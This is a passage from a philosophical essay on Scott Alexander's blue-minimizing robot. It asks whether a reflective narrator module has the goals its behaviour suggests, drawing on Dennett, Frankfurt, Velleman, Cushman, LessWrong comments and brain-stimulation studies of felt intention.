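The odds in favour of the quest are about 1.9 to 1 after one visit and about 0.19 to 1 after two. After three they are about 0.02 to 1, or roughly 50 to 1 against, and a careful narrator would drop its story.

The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 0.1. If the module thought its robot clumsy enough to shoot at the image 37 per cent of the time even if it did want less blue, the odds that it wants less blue would be about even after three visits, but about 0.001 to 1 after ten. The module could still keep the goal by changing the beliefs it attributes to the robot. If the robot, like Wei Dai's, always expects the next shot to work, the visits are no evidence against the goal.

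The module can make this change, but the new story is more specific than the old one and should start with lower odds. It also needs another supposed mistake to deal with the lens, which is the overfitting Alexander complained of. Dennett thinks an interpretation can fail this way, when its defender has to keep inventing stranger beliefs to protect it. In his example, someone is said not to have believed a gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates in foil. The module had to guess because it lacked access, but that doesn't explain why it kept the guess.

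### Where the choice of rooms decides

The result of this calculation depends entirely on one unusual room. With no holograms or lenses, as the robot's makers expected, "it wants less blue" predicts perfectly, and the module could not have found its mistake by betting. With white walls added, that description predicts badly. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system has agency depends on a frame that somebody must choose. It starts from a definition on which a thermostat is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal, but it argues that agency depends on a frame however the details of the definition are settled.

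Dennett accepts that many goals can fit a simple device. A thermostat's mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and only its connections make it a device for heating a room. If it could also detect shivering occupants, had some geographical information, and could buy its own fuel, it would be harder to imagine any other job it could do. The more ways a system has of sensing and acting, the fewer goals fit it. The laser has one input and one response, so a great many goals will fit its record. People have many of both, and Dennett thought that in practice rival interpretations of a whole person hardly ever work equally well.

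Dennett allows that two different accounts of a person's beliefs and desires can both predict her behaviour well. In his paper *Real Patterns*, Jones and Brown use different accounts to predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella. Each is right often enough to get rich by betting, and each attributes his errors to noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett holds that even if she does, this need not show that Brown's account was better overall, and that there may be no deeper fact about which account described her real beliefs. That may satisfy two gamblers who can spread their losses over many bets, but it is much less satisfactory for Ella if she is trying to understand herself and the case that matters to her is the one on which the accounts differ.

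A description can also predict every move a system makes without showing what the system would defend. "It wants to win" predicts the Go network's moves very well, but the network would do nothing to stop an engineer from retraining it to lose. Alexander's hacker test was meant to expose this difference. Dennett could reply that resisting a hacker is also behaviour, and that an observer who includes hackers among the circumstances will soon find out whether the system resists. But then a description's success in ordinary rooms is poor evidence of how the robot will respond to a hacker. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* keeps the intentional stance in its definition but also examines the system's internal workings. The module can't examine the robot's, so it would have to wait until somebody tried to change the program to find out whether the robot resists.

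## The view that the narrator is the agent and the reflex is not its own

In a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a LessWrong reader called endoself wrote that the module had no reason to care about the laser's record. Endoself imagined having their motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the muscles, replaced with the robot's program. The right conclusion would be "I have lost control of my motor cortex", not "I now care only about blue". Endoself thought the module should reason the same way, even though its robot has always worked like this. Once it learns how the robot works, it should conclude that it does not really care about blue, because the intelligence is the part that has preferences.

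On this view, the module is mistaken about who fires the laser. It has taken credit, and later blame, for what another machine in the same casing does. A second reader thought the module should experience the firing as a strange reflex, like a knee-jerk.

### A warning to people in blue

Another reader imagined what the module would say if it understood its position. The reader modelled the speech on someone who had a serious brain injury several years earlier and whose speech and reasoning had since adjusted to no longer controlling the body. The module says this is not a mental breakdown, because it has never controlled what its body does. It wishes its mind were not so badly put together, and tells anyone wearing a blue shirt to take it off or run before the robot turns round and sees them.

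The module could work this out without seeing the code because, unlike a bystander, it knows what it has just decided. It can decide to spare the next blue object and watch what happens. If the laser fires every time, the module's decisions evidently don't control it. A module that already believed in the quest would have little reason to try this, because in ordinary rooms the laser does what the module wants and so seems to be under its control. The lens makes the laser's behaviour differ from what the module wants, which gives the module a chance to infer that it was never in control.

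The warning also gives the module a little indirect influence over the laser. If people in blue run away, the camera sees less blue and the laser fires less often, although its program has not changed. Giving the warning also shows that the module wants people to be safe, a value it did not get by studying the laser.

### Asking the part that can reflect

A reader called steven0461 made a more general case for listening to the narrator. Wei Dai had asked what his own robot, which models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, "actually wants" when the world is not a grid. steven0461 replied that the robot doesn't care about that question, but people care what they actually want because they have an extra part that can think about it, so we can ask that part instead of looking only at what they do automatically. steven0461 added that if their own picture of the world changed that drastically,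 they would offer a few guesses and want to defer to a smarter version of themselves.

Someone's unreflective behaviour may closely match that of a robot with a certain ranking of outcomes, but this gives the person no reason to keep following that ranking after deciding that they don't want to. Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices *revealed preferences*, and steven0461 complained that many people on the forum seemed to think it irrational for stated preferences to differ from these.

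One reader replied that people's philosophical intuitions differ much more than their basic desires do, so looking for values in the reflective part of the mind would find very diverse values. This reader's own philosophical values seemed to give a lot of weight to basic desires. For people like that, looking in the reflective part leads partly back to those desires, though the reflective part still determines how much they count.

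### Whose desire it is

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explains how someone can have a desire that is not fully their own. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to move them to act has what he calls a second-order volition.

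Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He thereby identifies with that desire and makes it more truly his own, so he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own drives him to take the drug. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which of them wins. He may think hard about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who takes it.

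After someone fits the lens, the module sounds like the unwilling addict, but it has a better claim to disown what happens. The addict's craving is still literally his desire, and he satisfies it when he takes the drug, whereas the module need not have any craving to fire. Its position is closer to a case at the start of Frankfurt's essay *Identification and externality* (1988), where someone's arm rises because of a muscular spasm and not because they raise it to give a signal. Frankfurt also describes someone idly drumming their fingers on a table, which is not quite an action but doesn't merely happen to the person either. Much human habit is probably more like drumming than like a spasm, so endoself's claims about the robot do not carry over easily to people.

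Before the lens, the module approves of the shooting. This makes it look like a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to strengthen the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt says this man has made the craving his own and takes the drug freely, even though he could not have resisted it. The craving moves him because of his physical condition and also because he wants it to. The module's approval plays no part in making the robot fire. If the threshold drifted upwards and the robot stopped firing, the module could not make it start again. So by Frankfurt's reasoning, approving of the quest would not be enough to make it the module's own.

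Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), objected that second-order volitions are just more desires. Adding one to a conflict between desires only adds another competing desire, and a person could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Watson instead separated desires by their source. Some come from judging that a thing is good, while others come from appetite, emotion or upbringing, regardless of what the person judges to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing any good in it. Watson defined a person's values as the principles and ends they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life.

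This is close to steven0461's advice to ask the part that reflects. It also accounts for the reader whose philosophy gave weight to primitive desires. People value dinner partly because they get hungry, as Watson points out, and many would think it a loss to live on tasteless capsules and never feel hunger again.

Endoself went further and said that the intelligence is the person. An example in Scanlon's *Reasons and Passions* (2002) makes this hard to accept. A husband is sure that his wife's feelings matter, but they don't come to mind when he is making plans with other people, so he has to remind himself to consider them. She might appreciate the effort and still reasonably regret that he needs to make it. Scanlon thinks that spontaneous reactions belong to a person just as considered judgements do.

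Scanlon's reasons do not extend to the laser, however. The husband's reactions involve seeing something as a reason or failing to, and they would follow his judgement if he were fully rational. But no improvement in the module's reasoning would change when the laser fires. If the module felt a pull towards firing whenever blue came into view, and the blue seemed to it a reason to fire, then on Scanlon's argument the pull would belong to the module even if the module disapproved of it. Alexander's description does not give the module any such feeling.

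### Finding out and making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of treating a question about your own attitudes. You can treat it as theoretical and look for evidence about yourself, as you would about anyone else, or you can treat it as deliberative and make up your mind. The philosopher Lucy O'Brien, discussing his book, describes this as the difference between asking "what do I believe?" and asking "what to believe?" If a friend asks whether you think a bridge is safe, you normally think about the bridge, not about how often you have crossed it. When you state an attitude you reached by deliberating, you *avow* it.

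Alexander's module infers what it wants from a pile of burnt blue things, just as it would infer what a stranger wanted. Moran calls this a spectator's stance towards the self and rejects it as an account of how people know their own minds. The module never asks whether blue things are worth destroying. If it had, it would probably have found nothing wrong with them, and could then have said "I don't care about blue" while the laser kept firing. The bets in the previous section could not have shown whether the module cares about blue, because they only test whether a goal or a rule better predicts the laser's next shot.

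Moran thinks people have to take their record into account. He discusses a gambler who has resolved to stay away from the gaming tables. As the one deciding, the gambler has committed himself to this, but he also knows his history, and from that point of view his resolution is a psychological fact about him, with a certain strength. Moran holds that an agent can't give up either point of view. If the gambler consults only his history, he is merely forecasting what he will do, and if he consults only his resolution, he may well end up back at the tables. The module's history with the laser is worse than the gambler's, because its resolutions have never made any difference.

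O'Brien finds two kinds of authority in Moran's discussion: knowing best what one's attitude is, and being the one who decides what it will be. She finds it unclear how the second kind produces knowledge. Even if it does, the module's knowledge would be limited. The module may be able to decide whether it values a world without blue, and if so, it can say with authority whether it does. But it doesn't decide whether the laser fires, so it has no special authority of either kind about that.

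### What patients say when a surgeon moves them

Alexander doubted that endoself would notice the loss of control. He wrote that when a neurosurgeon stimulates the part of the motor cortex that moves the arm and asks why the arm moved, the patient often says that it itched or was in an uncomfortable position. He also wrote that some patients who cannot move an arm after brain damage say that they just don't feel like moving it, or that it isn't their real arm. If he is right, endoself would give a reason of its own for every shot.

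The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who operated on conscious patients, reported the opposite. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he wrote that he had often made a patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex, and that when he asked about it, the patient always answered that Penfield had done it. When he made patients vocalise, they said he had pulled the sound out of them. Penfield was stimulating the region that Alexander names, and his patients reached the same conclusion as endoself. But they knew that a surgeon was working on their brains, so they had an obvious explanation that the module lacks.

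Alexander's description fits a patient of the physiologist José Delgado much better. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), Delgado reported stimulating the patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres deep in the brain, six times over two days. Each time, the patient's head turned and the body slowly followed, as if the patient were looking for something. When Delgado asked what the patient was doing, the answers included looking for slippers, having heard a noise and feeling restless. The patient thought the movements were spontaneous. But Delgado could not tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then explained, or a hallucination that gave the patient a reason to look round. If it caused a hallucination, "I heard a noise" may have been an honest and fairly accurate answer. This was also only one patient, and the electrode was not in the motor cortex.

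Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, produced intentions without movements, and movements without awareness of moving, by electrically stimulating the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, produced a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same area on the left produced an intention to move the lips and talk. Discover magazine reported that a 76-year-old man, asked whether he had moved, said no, he had felt a desire to roll his tongue in his mouth.

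With a stronger current at the parietal sites, patients believed they had moved. A 42-year-old man said his hand had moved, although the researchers detected no muscle activity. When Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex, which lies just in front of the motor cortex, patients' mouths and limbs did move, but the patients firmly denied it. Alexander described a real movement for which the patient makes up a reason, and neither result matches that description. The premotor patients believed they had kept still, so they had nothing to explain.

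The parietal patients accepted the desires as their own. According to National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, they all used words such as "will" and "wanting to" without prompting. The article contrasts them with patients in a 1991 experiment in which Itzhak Fried stimulated the supplementary motor area, another region involved in movement. Those patients felt a strong urge to move, but it seemed irrepressible and beyond their will. With enough current, Fried could also produce the movement.

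An electrode can therefore cause one urge that feels like the patient's own and another that feels foreign, before the patient has had a chance to reflect on either. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to tell which desires are their own by how they feel. Frankfurt's test depends instead on whether the patient wants the desire to lead to action, and a man who suddenly feels like rolling his tongue may have no opinion about that.

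Better evidence supports Alexander's example of patients who cannot move an arm and deny that anything is wrong. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* (2020) describes experiments in which awake patients performed a task with one hand and reported how it was going. The researchers chose the premotor cortex because of evidence from brain-damaged patients with disordered awareness of movement. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals, stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left the patients unaware that they had stopped.

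So endoself's conclusion probably depends on where the surgeon connects the robot's program. If the program replaced only the motor cortex, the reports of Penfield's patients suggest that endoself would disown the shots. If it also stimulated the parietal cortex, endoself might feel a desire to fire before each shot and say "I wanted to". Alexander's robot is more like the first case, since its module gets no such signal from the controller. But Penfield's patients could notice the difference because they were used to controlling their hands. The module has never controlled the laser, so it would have to discover its lack of control by experiment.

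One reader doubted that invented reasons would satisfy anyone for more than a day. Even if the feeling of control persisted, this reader expected to eventually notice it was false and disregard it, at least in verbal reasoning. Another reader joked that the swap had already happened two days earlier and the first reader hadn't noticed. Brief stimulation during an operation can't settle whether people would notice over time. Split-brain patients are a better test because they live with their condition for years.

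### The robot that defers to a wiser self

The hardest objection to steven0461 came from a reader who imagined a conversation with Wei Dai's robot. Someone asks the robot which system should decide what it wants. It answers that a better version of itself should, perhaps one that is smarter, nicer to strangers and less likely to overlook moral considerations. It admits that this is probably not precise enough, suggests that someone might read its source code to find out what it means by "right", and then goes back to zapping blue objects.

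This is close to what steven0461 said about deferring to a smarter self. The objector accepted that asking the reflective part might be how human preferences come about, but denied that it was a general way to find out what a system wants. If we believed this robot's answer, we would credit it with a concern for strangers that has never affected any of its shots.

A variant of the robot suggests that follow-up questions could test the answer. This robot says it wants to make babies happy and to help grandmother out of a burning building without killing her. It soon says the list is too complicated and asks for a wiser version of itself to be consulted. Its words are a recording, so it can answer the two questions its designer expected, but it blows up if anyone asks it to clarify the last answer. Alexander's module has human-level intelligence, so it could go on to explain why strangers matter,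 consider difficult cases and change its mind.

Fluent answers don't prove that there is a value behind them. Watson requires a person's values to have considerable influence on what moves them to act. If an alleged value never inclined someone to act in appropriate circumstances, that would count against its being their value. The deferring robot seems to do poorly by this standard, because it fires at blue whatever it says about strangers.

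A module with no connection to the laser has never been able to act on its values by controlling it, so the shots are not evidence that the module is insincere. A better test would give it something it can control. The module that tells people in blue to run already uses its voice to protect them. If an engineer also gave it a switch that cut the laser's power, and it understood the switch but didn't use it while people in blue walked past, its talk of caring about them would be hard to believe.

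A narrator without influence can therefore have values and report them truthfully, but its reports don't help predict what the rest of the machine will do. The module may be telling the truth when it says "I don't want to hurt anyone", but a person in a blue shirt is still in danger from the laser. Deferring to a wiser self would not remove that danger unless the wiser self were connected to the laser.

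## The view that telling the story can make the goal

The quest in the module's story began as a bad guess about a six-line program. But if the module could act on its guess, the robot might start doing what the guess describes, and the story would become true because the module had told it. Some philosophers and psychologists think people get goals this way. The philosophers' version of the argument started with a robot that writes novels, quite unlike Alexander's.

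### Gilbert

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) imagines a computer that can write a passable novel. Its designers have given it plenty of information and some partly random ways of starting a story, but they don't know what it will write. When they switch it on, it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what looks like the autobiography of Gilbert, a character they did not design. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious and doesn't know that it is inventing anyone.

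Dennett then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television eye, and Gilbert's adventures begin to match the robot's. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, somebody who looks like you soon hits Gilbert with one in the novel. If the robot is stuck in a locked closet, it calls for help, and whoever lets it out receives a thank-you note signed "Love, Gilbert". Dennett still maintains that the robot's computer is not a self. He thinks the same is true of human brains, which unknowingly produce an autobiography whose chief character is the self.

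Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity, which has a position but no mass or colour, and helps people predict when a chair will tip over. Even if an engine's centre of gravity always coincided with one iron atom in the crankshaft, it would be a mistake to say that the atom was the centre of gravity. Dennett thinks that anyone who searches the brain for the self makes the same mistake. *Artifactual selves*, his reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, adds the example of the Equator, which is an abstraction but not an illusion.

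Some questions about fictional characters have no answer because the author never settled them. Aristotle either had a mole on his left shoulder blade or didn't, but Conan Doyle never settled whether Sherlock Holmes had one. An author can settle such a question later. Dennett imagines readers asking John Updike, who wrote several novels about a man called Rabbit Angstrom, for another about Rabbit's early days as a basketball player. Updike would be inventing facts about those days, not revealing ones he had kept back, and from then on they would be true of Rabbit. Dennett thinks that people do this with themselves whenever others question them, and that their selves become more definite as they answer.

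If someone asks Alexander's module whether its quest extends to holograms, its answer could be a new decision about the quest rather than a report of an old one, because the module may never have considered the question. But the answer doesn't control where the laser points. Gilbert's robot seems to have the same limitation. Its novel draws on its life, but Dennett never describes the robot doing something because it has written that Gilbert would.

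The philosopher Ismael (2006) writes that if Dennett is right, taking an autobiography for an accurate portrait of what drives behaviour is like mistaking an engine's smoke for its power. This is close to Alexander's comparison of thoughts with status messages. Yet Dennett's own essay includes a speculation, adapted from the writer Julian Jaynes, in which words help to cause behaviour. In it, early humans who were stuck on a problem habitually asked for help out loud. One day somebody asked with nobody else around, heard the question, and an answer came to mind. Hearing the question had prompted a part of the brain that the question could not reach internally. If something like this happened, talking to oneself can change what one does next.

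### The robot that does what it says

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, accepts most of Dennett's account but thinks that Gilbert can be real. In *The Self as Narrator*, a 2005 essay reprinted in the book, he argues that a robot clever enough to send thank-you notes would also be clever enough to announce that it was going back into the closet and ask people not to lock the door. It would then go in, because otherwise it might get stuck somewhere else while its rescuers searched the closet. This robot can keep its story consistent with its life either by writing down what has happened or by saying what it will do and then doing it.

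Velleman finds the same thing in Dennett's example of Sybil, a patient who seemed to have many personalities. Dennett reports a sceptical explanation, that she and her therapist were writing a novel together, and adds that she went out and engaged with the world as these new characters. Velleman says that, if so, she was acting out her story as well as telling it.

He describes how this might work inside Gilbert. One program is steering the robot towards the supply closet for new batteries, while another is steering it towards the library to fetch a book for a faculty member. A narrative module keeps the robot's autobiography up to date, and the robot is disposed to make that story come true. This disposition could not send the robot anywhere by itself, but it can decide where the robot goes when the other programs are fairly evenly balanced. If the module outputs "I'm heading for the library",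 the robot goes there. If the module had named the supply closet instead, the robot would have gone there and made that statement true.

The module continues the story with whichever action makes it more coherent, which for Velleman means, roughly, the action that its causes would best explain. When the robot finds itself locked in, a program for escaping danger starts up, and the module records that Gilbert is getting frightened. It would make sense for Gilbert to break down the door next, but not to back up his hard disk. So the module writes that he is breaking down the door, and the disposition to make the story true adds its force to that of the fear. Velleman holds that the facts that would make an action intelligible in this way are the agent's reasons for doing it. Defining a coherent story as one whose hero acts for good reasons would therefore be circular, so he relies on causal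 explanation instead.

People do something similar when they potter about the office at the end of the day, say "I'm going home", and leave because they have said it. Velleman calls the hero of such a story both fictive and true. The hero is fictive because the narrator makes up what the hero will do next, and true because the narrator, like the hero, really does make up what to do next and then do it.

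Gilbert's designers could build in the disposition to live up to a story. To explain why people would have it, Velleman draws on the psychologist Prescott Lecky's *Self-Consistency* (1945). Lecky thought that nobody can feel secure in a world they don't understand, and that the most constant thing in anyone's experience is themselves. People therefore need to make sense of their own conduct. They can do this by looking for an explanation of what they have done, or by sticking to actions they already know how to explain.

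Lecky's main example is an intelligent student who can't learn to spell, however many extra lessons he gets. The student has accepted that he is a poor speller, and he resists learning because spelling well would not fit his idea of himself. Lecky adds that the student misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal. Velleman thinks this is exaggerated, since many other causes contribute to bad spelling and to honesty, but he would like to believe that the wish to be consistent is one of them. He admits that his reasons are philosophical, since a motive for doing what makes sense to oneself would explain how people can act for reasons and govern themselves. He looks for evidence in experiments where people revise their attitudes to fit what they have done. If Lecky is even partly right about the student, people can make a story about themselves true by telling it, and be harmed as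 a result.

The philosopher Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, argues that if there are no real selves to begin with, narratives can't bring them into existence. This objection is weaker against Velleman's claim about Gilbert's actions than against Dennett's claim about selves, because the robot has wheels and competing programs before it tells any story, and the story only helps decide which program wins.

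This also limits what a story can do. Velleman says that "I'm leaving" has no effect if the speaker's motives for staying are too strong or if the speaker was certain to leave anyway. The narrator can influence behaviour only between these extremes, and it can do very little in Alexander's robot because the controller has a single rule and no competing program for a narrator to favour. Even if an engineer gave the module the same influence as Gilbert's, saying "I'm going to burn the projector" would support an option that no part of the controller had produced. The story could turn this reflex into a quest only by supplying a purpose that the controller never had.

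### Reading a purpose into the past

In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, suggested that people may acquire goals by treating their past behaviour as if a coherent agent had produced it. On this view, they ask what that agent would have been trying to do and adopt the answer as a goal. He calls this the FIAT hypothesis, for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos" (*telos* is Greek for an end or purpose).

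Newborns turn away from pain, look for food when hungry and attend to faces, all without having goals in the strict sense. Later the child interprets this behaviour as aiming at something and begins to use the supposed aim to choose what to do. It then goes further towards that aim, and more consistently, than its reflexes alone had taken it. These new actions become part of the behaviour the child later interprets, so the goals it has already adopted help to suggest new ones. Children also read aims into what their parents and leaders do, and adopt some of those.

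The fear of death could arise in this way. A child has avoided pain, illness, being lost and being alone, and death looks like an extreme version of all of them. A person asked to find one purpose behind all this avoidance might well settle on staying alive. This would help explain how evolution could produce creatures that want to avoid death, even though it can't program the concept of death into them directly. It would only have to build in the separate aversions and a tendency to look for a purpose behind them. Similarly, someone who has spent years earning money to buy things might conclude that they care about money itself, and keep earning it when they have nothing left to buy. tsvibt allows that there are probably many other explanations of such people.

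He compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward function that scores what happens, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. On this hypothesis, people infer a reward function from their own behaviour and then train themselves on it. A mistaken inference may go unnoticed, because the training brings their behaviour into line with the inferred function.

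But many reward functions can account for the same behaviour, and tsvibt admits that he has not said how people choose among them. He quotes Sam Eisenstat, who had discussed the idea with him, as saying that "interpretation needs a criterion". One of his examples shows the difficulty. Infants take a special interest in snakes and spiders without clearly fearing them. An older child might interpret this interest as a sign that the animals are important, and guess that this is because they are dangerous. But the child could equally guess that they are good to eat. Infants are also especially interested in human faces, and people don't generally grow up to regard faces as threats. He asks what the hypothesis would *not* explain.

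Alexander's module has just as much choice. The pile of burnt blue things fits three goals equally well: ridding the world of blue, keeping blue out of the camera's picture, and protecting somebody from men in blue uniforms. If the module could aim the laser, the first goal would lead it to burn the hologram projector, the second might lead it to burn its own camera, and the third would give it no reason to burn anything in that room. Something other than past behaviour would therefore have to determine which goal it adopted.

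The hypothesis is also hard to test, though tsvibt suggests one comparison. Someone who only pretends to hold a value to impress others has less reason to act on it when nobody is watching, whereas someone who has adopted the value should act on it anyway. Other explanations are harder to distinguish from the hypothesis. People who keep putting money into a failing project may have inferred from their earlier payments that they value it, or they may just have a built-in tendency to finish what they start. He thinks both could be correct, since evolution might have given people many narrow tendencies that together have the effect of adopting a purpose.

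### Useful mistakes

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that it is often useful for people to adopt a purpose they didn't have when they acted. By rationalisation he means acting first, then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action reasonable, and finally adopting them. Much human behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which don't work by comparing the likely results of different actions. But evolution, reward and cultural selection have shaped them, so the actions they produce tend to be good ones. A person who reads a reason into such an action is usually wrong about its cause but may still learn something worth knowing.

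He gives the example of an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If it then forms this belief by observing what it just did, the belief is true about heights but wrong as an explanation of why it moved. In Fiji, a taboo stops pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic, although people there don't know exactly which or why. A mother who concludes that the forbidden fish must be dangerous can work out that she shouldn't feed them to her baby or to sick people either. The taboo only ruled out eating the fish herself, but the belief, together with her desire to keep people well, can guide many other actions.

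Cushman writes the inference in the form of Bayes' rule. If *a* is the action, *d* a set of desires and *b* a set of beliefs, then

*P*(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *d*, *b*) × *P*(*d*, *b*)

The probability of a set of desires and beliefs, given an action, is proportional to how likely they would make the action, multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about venom recoils from a snake. Recoiling would make sense if she believed that snakes bite or that they fire crossbows, but she already knows that animals can't use crossbows. Such prior knowledge partly fills the gap in the FIAT hypothesis. It helps Alexander's module less, because the module has plenty of information about the world but only the laser's record as evidence of which desires it is likely to have.

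The inference is useful only when something has fitted the behaviour to its circumstances. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake can treat the jump as a false alarm rather than conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. The module could also treat the shots at the hologram as false alarms. The shots at blue uniforms do carry information about what the designers wanted, which was to stop terrorists who happened to wear blue. A module that adopted the goal of destroying blue would be pursuing a crude proxy for that purpose, and doing so more cleverly than the robot could by reflex.

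*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with commentaries, many of them critical. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that people rationalise to protect their reputations. People are less inclined to rationalise things they did in private, and having to justify a decision often makes them choose the option that is easiest to defend rather than the best one. Altay and Mercier cite Briley, Morris and Simonson, who found that having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise and people in the United States less likely to. Their own explanation of why people stick to their rationalisations is that giving others a reason creates a commitment, and people lose standing if they break it. Alexander's advice to announce that you are learning Swahili relies on this. A story can therefore change behaviour through its audience, even if the person telling it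 never acquires the desire it mentions.

Cushman replied by separating two functions of rationalisation. Self-serving rationalisation makes a person look good and generally makes their reasoning worse, while self-benefitting rationalisation extracts useful information from instincts, habits and norms. He accepted that the self-serving kind is more typical. The same mechanism might serve both functions.

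Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach objected to Cushman's treatment of habits. They argued that when a habit works, the belief and desire behind it already existed, so nobody needs to invent them. When it misfires, they argued, as when a parent switches on the light in a sleeping baby's room, the action doesn't serve the parent's ends. Cushman answered that some habits record only how rewarding an action has been in a given situation, and never depended on a belief about why it worked.

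Several commentators, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubted that the effect is large. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, cited in the original article, volunteers who wrongly believed they had chosen a holiday destination came to prefer it by only 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman pointed out that these volunteers had only clicked on nonsense words, and that a sensible person would learn little about their own tastes from that. This is a reasonable explanation for the small shift, but it also means that such experiments give little support to the useful kind of rationalisation. Cushman called for new experiments to measure how often it happens and how strong it is.

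In *The rationale of rationalization* (2020), Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues, including Dennett, broadly agreed that rationalisation is a useful fiction, but found Cushman's article ambiguous about whether beliefs and desires are themselves real. If they aren't, it is unclear what a person adopts when adopting a story. Cushman replied that ample evidence shows that people build models of cause and effect and use them to compare possible actions. People often do this when they turn up a thermostat, but the thermostat does nothing like it when it changes the temperature. His theory depends on this difference, because a new desire can lead to new actions only in a system that plans.

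### Four verdicts in the hologram room

Reasoning can also shape habits. Cushman describes an Olympic skier who walks the course, then imagines skiing it again and again in her hotel room, so that she no longer has to plan when she skis it at nearly 80 miles an hour. A narrator might train a controller in a similar way.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an engineer gives the blue robot a second possible response. When its camera detects a blue hologram, the controller can fire either at the image or at the projector, and it picks the response with the greater habit strength. Firing at the hologram starts with a strength of 1, and firing at the projector starts with 0. After each visit the module, which believes in its quest, judges that the projector was the right target. Each judgement moves both strengths a fifth of the remaining way towards the values they would have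 in a robot that fitted this story perfectly, which are 0 for the hologram and 1 for the projector.

| Verdicts so far | Hologram | Projector | Target on the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Hologram |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Hologram |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Hologram |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Hologram |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Projector |

After *n* verdicts the hologram's strength is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below a half when *n* is 4, so the robot burns the projector on its fifth visit. If the module then stops giving verdicts, the strengths don't change, and the robot will also burn the next projector it meets.

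The evidence from the first four visits all counts against the module's story. The careful narrator that began with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the quest would have considered it unlikely after two visits. If it then stopped recommending the projector, it would have given only one verdict, and the projector's strength would have stayed at 0.20. A narrator can thus prevent its story from coming true by responding properly to evidence against it. A narrator that knew about its own influence would not have this problem. It could say that it was turning the robot into a destroyer of projectors, expect the first four shots to hit the hologram, and not treat them as a reason to give up. Velleman's narrator is in this position, because it counts its own words among the causes of what happens next.

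The number of verdicts needed depends on how far each one moves the strengths. If each verdict moved them only a twentieth of the way, the projector would not take the lead until the fourteenth verdict.

### A goal or a new reflex

A robot that wanted less blue would burn the projector, but the retrained controller may just have a better reflex. One way to find out is to put the robot in a room where the projector stands behind thick glass that the laser can't penetrate, with its power cable lying across the floor. A robot that wanted less blue, and knew that the cable powered the projector, would burn the cable. The retrained robot fires at the glass because it has a habit of firing at projectors but not at cables, so it still fails Alexander's test of changing the context.

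A module that was still talking could recommend the cable. If the engineer had made that response available too, the robot would learn it after a few more verdicts, and could then learn a different response in the next room. The means would change while the outcome stayed the same, so the module and the controller together would have a goal in the strict sense, though they would pursue it very slowly. For the controller to have the goal without the module's help, the story would have to give it the ability to forecast and compare the results of its actions, as Alexander's utility-maximiser does, and not just a stronger habit. Cushman assumes that people already have such a planning system, so they can adopt a desire and use it in an unfamiliar room straight away.

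Even if the robot acquired the goal in this way, the module would still be wrong to use that goal to explain the robot's earlier laser shots at blue uniforms, because the robot did not have the goal when it fired them.

In Alexander's original robot, the module's verdicts don't change the strengths. The hologram stays at 1 and the projector at 0 however many verdicts the module gives, so its story creates no goal in the controller. The story may still create a goal in the module. On the FIAT hypothesis, the module could have come to care about destroying blue things by interpreting the laser's behaviour as an attempt to destroy them. That would explain its shame under the lens, since it would be failing at a goal that it, but not the laser, had adopted. If it still wanted the hologram gone, it could ask a passer-by to unplug the projector.

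## Do people know why they act, or guess as an observer would?

Alexander thinks that people explain their own behaviour much as his module does, by guessing as an observer would. Psychologists have tested this idea by influencing what people do, usually without telling them, and then asking why they did it. A striking answer came from a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the half of the brain that acted and the half that spoke.

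### The shovel and the chicken shed

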